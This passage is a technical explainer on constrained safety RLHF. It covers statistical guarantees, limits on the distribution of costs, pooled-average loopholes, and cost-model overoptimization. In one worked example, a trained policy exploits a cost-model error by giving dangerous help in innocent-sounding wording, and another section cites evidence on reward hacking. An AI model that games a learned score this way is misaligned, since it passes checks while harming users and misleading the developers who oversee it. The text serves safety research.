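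In 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, so this result only just supports the promised maximum of 10%. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B under five limits from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF exceeded the limits of −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five, but they did only one run per limit.

### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

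The average can also hide a small number of very harmful answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full range of costs with that of the reference model. Their method, RAD, sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest. If Q(q) is the cost at position q in that order, where q runs from 0 to 1, the requirement is

∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

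If the new model is no worse at any position, its average cost is at least κ lower than the reference model's. A developer can also give extra weight to the high-cost end, and the same reasoning then applies to measures such as the average cost of the worst tenth (CVaR).

The condition that no position gets worse is essential because the formula includes only improvements. A model whose costs fell by 20 in the lower half and rose by 30 in the worst tenth would satisfy κ = 10. Chittepu and colleagues report that the deterioration typically shrinks towards zero by the end of training, but the constraint doesn't enforce this.

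They tested RAD on Qwen2.5-3B with κ = 10. In the table, the trained cost model classifies BeaverTails answers as safe or unsafe. The last two columns compare each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and ties excluded.

| Training | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
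| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, weight on the worst answers (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Focusing on the worst answers seems to help a little, though most of the HarmBench figures vary by several points between training runs. The CVaR version was somewhat less helpful than Safe RLHF, while the exponential version was about as helpful.

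### One class of prompts can break the limit

All of these methods pool the prompts, so low costs on one kind of prompt can offset high costs on another.

| Prompts | Share | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | −5 |
| Questions about doses of medicine | 10% | +20 |
| All prompts | 100% | −2.5 |

The model meets the limit with 2.5 to spare, although its typical answer about doses is well on the harmful side. The multiplier falls, so training favours helpfulness even more. The model would also pass the HC-RLHF test. Lowering the limit to −3 might not help, because the model could satisfy it by reducing the cost of everyday answers from −5 to about −5.6.

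The average also depends on who uses the model. If questions about doses made up more than 20% of prompts, as they might on a health website, the same model would exceed the limit.

A limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of answers would catch the problem here, since that average is at least 20. It could still miss a rarer class of prompts. If only 1% of the prompts were about doses and every everyday answer had a cost of −5, the worst tenth would average −2.5.

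The problem arises partly because very safe answers have negative costs. If the developer counted only positive costs, the everyday answers could no longer offset the others, and the average would be at least 2. A more direct solution is to set a separate limit for each class, each with its own multiplier. Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories would be a natural starting point, but a developer can only set limits for classes they have thought of.

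### Errors in the learned cost

Even with a limit for every class, the guarantee applies to the learned cost, not to harm itself. The cost models in Safe RLHF's three rounds ranked pairs of answers correctly about 75% of the time. Another cost model, which Dai and colleagues trained for evaluation on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or harmful.

The zero point can be wrong too. Comparisons only show differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the cost of every answer to a prompt would fit them equally well. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero with the safety labels, but HC-RLHF leaves out that part of the training. Its statistical guarantee is sound, but its limit of zero may not be the point where answers become harmful.

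Optimisation makes such errors more serious because it favours answers that score well by mistake. Most of the evidence comes from reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. Training against a smaller model almost always raises that model's score, but the gold score improves only for a while and then often declines, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem.

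*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) attributes this decline to the reward model's limited training data, since the model predicts poorly on answers unlike those in that data. The KL penalty is meant to keep the language model close to familiar answers, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that it hasn't been enough to prevent reward hacking.

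The same thing can happen with a cost model. Suppose the dangerous request, with β = 1, has a third answer that gives the same dangerous help in innocent-sounding language. Its reward is 4, and the cost model mistakenly assigns it a cost of −5, the same as a refusal. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of this answer against a refusal by e⁴, or about 55. If the reference model wrote one such answer for every 50 refusals, the trained model would write more of them than refusals. Raising λ wouldn't change these odds, since the two answers have the same learned cost.

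### Constraints that cap a learned score

Constraints can also limit how far training optimizes a faulty score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) considered rewards made up of several simpler reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. Beyond a certain point on each model, a higher score no longer means a better answer. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the reward models significantly affects where these points lie, so testing each model separately can lead to capping its score at the wrong level.

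One method uses constraints to keep each score within its useful range, with Lagrange multipliers setting the weights during training. This improved performance in evaluation. The method resembles the clipping in a thresholded ordering, but it limits scores because high ones can't be trusted.

As a baseline, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a version with one reward model, in which the language model must reach a target score while staying as close as possible to the reference model. To find the target, the researchers first train models without the KL penalty and compare their scores with those of a gold model. A developer without a gold model would need human evaluations instead. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a procedure that searches for the caps during a single training run, but it too needs a better measure of quality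 than the reward models.

Safe RLHF sets a limit on the cost score but not on the reward score, which only the KL penalty restrains. Once the average cost is within the limit, the multiplier falls and training puts less weight on reducing the cost further. A tighter limit makes training reduce the cost score more, which could take it past the point where a lower score means less harm.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, instead train the policy against the worst objective in a set of plausible ones, such as all those within some distance of the estimate. This protects against errors inside the set, so the developer has to know roughly how wrong the learned score could be. Their proofs for learned policies guarantee convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement, and not to the best policy.

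### Testing and tightening a limit

The same errors in the cost model affect a weighted sum, and defenders of constraints can add that a developer can at least test and tighten a stated limit. For example, in HC-RLHF's comparison at −9 and −12, a check on held-out prompts showed that the Safe RLHF models had missed their targets. A developer could apply the same test to a model trained with fixed weights, but after a failure they would have to guess how much a larger weight would change the average cost, whereas with a constraint they lower the limit by the amount of the shortfall.

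The test can measure harm only if people judge the answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests in addition to the reward model's score. The number of labels is manageable. If people find no harmful answers among 300 random ones in a category, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers in that category are harmful. Covering all 14 of Safe RLHF's categories would take 4,200 labels, about as many as the 4,000 prompts that HC-RLHF set aside.

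When a model fails in one category, the developer can collect more labels there, retrain the cost model and give the category its own limit. The next test needs new prompts, since a model can learn to do well on the old ones. Random prompts are also a poor test of how the model handles users who search for a wording that gets a harmful response, which is why Dai and colleagues had researchers attack each new model before training the next.
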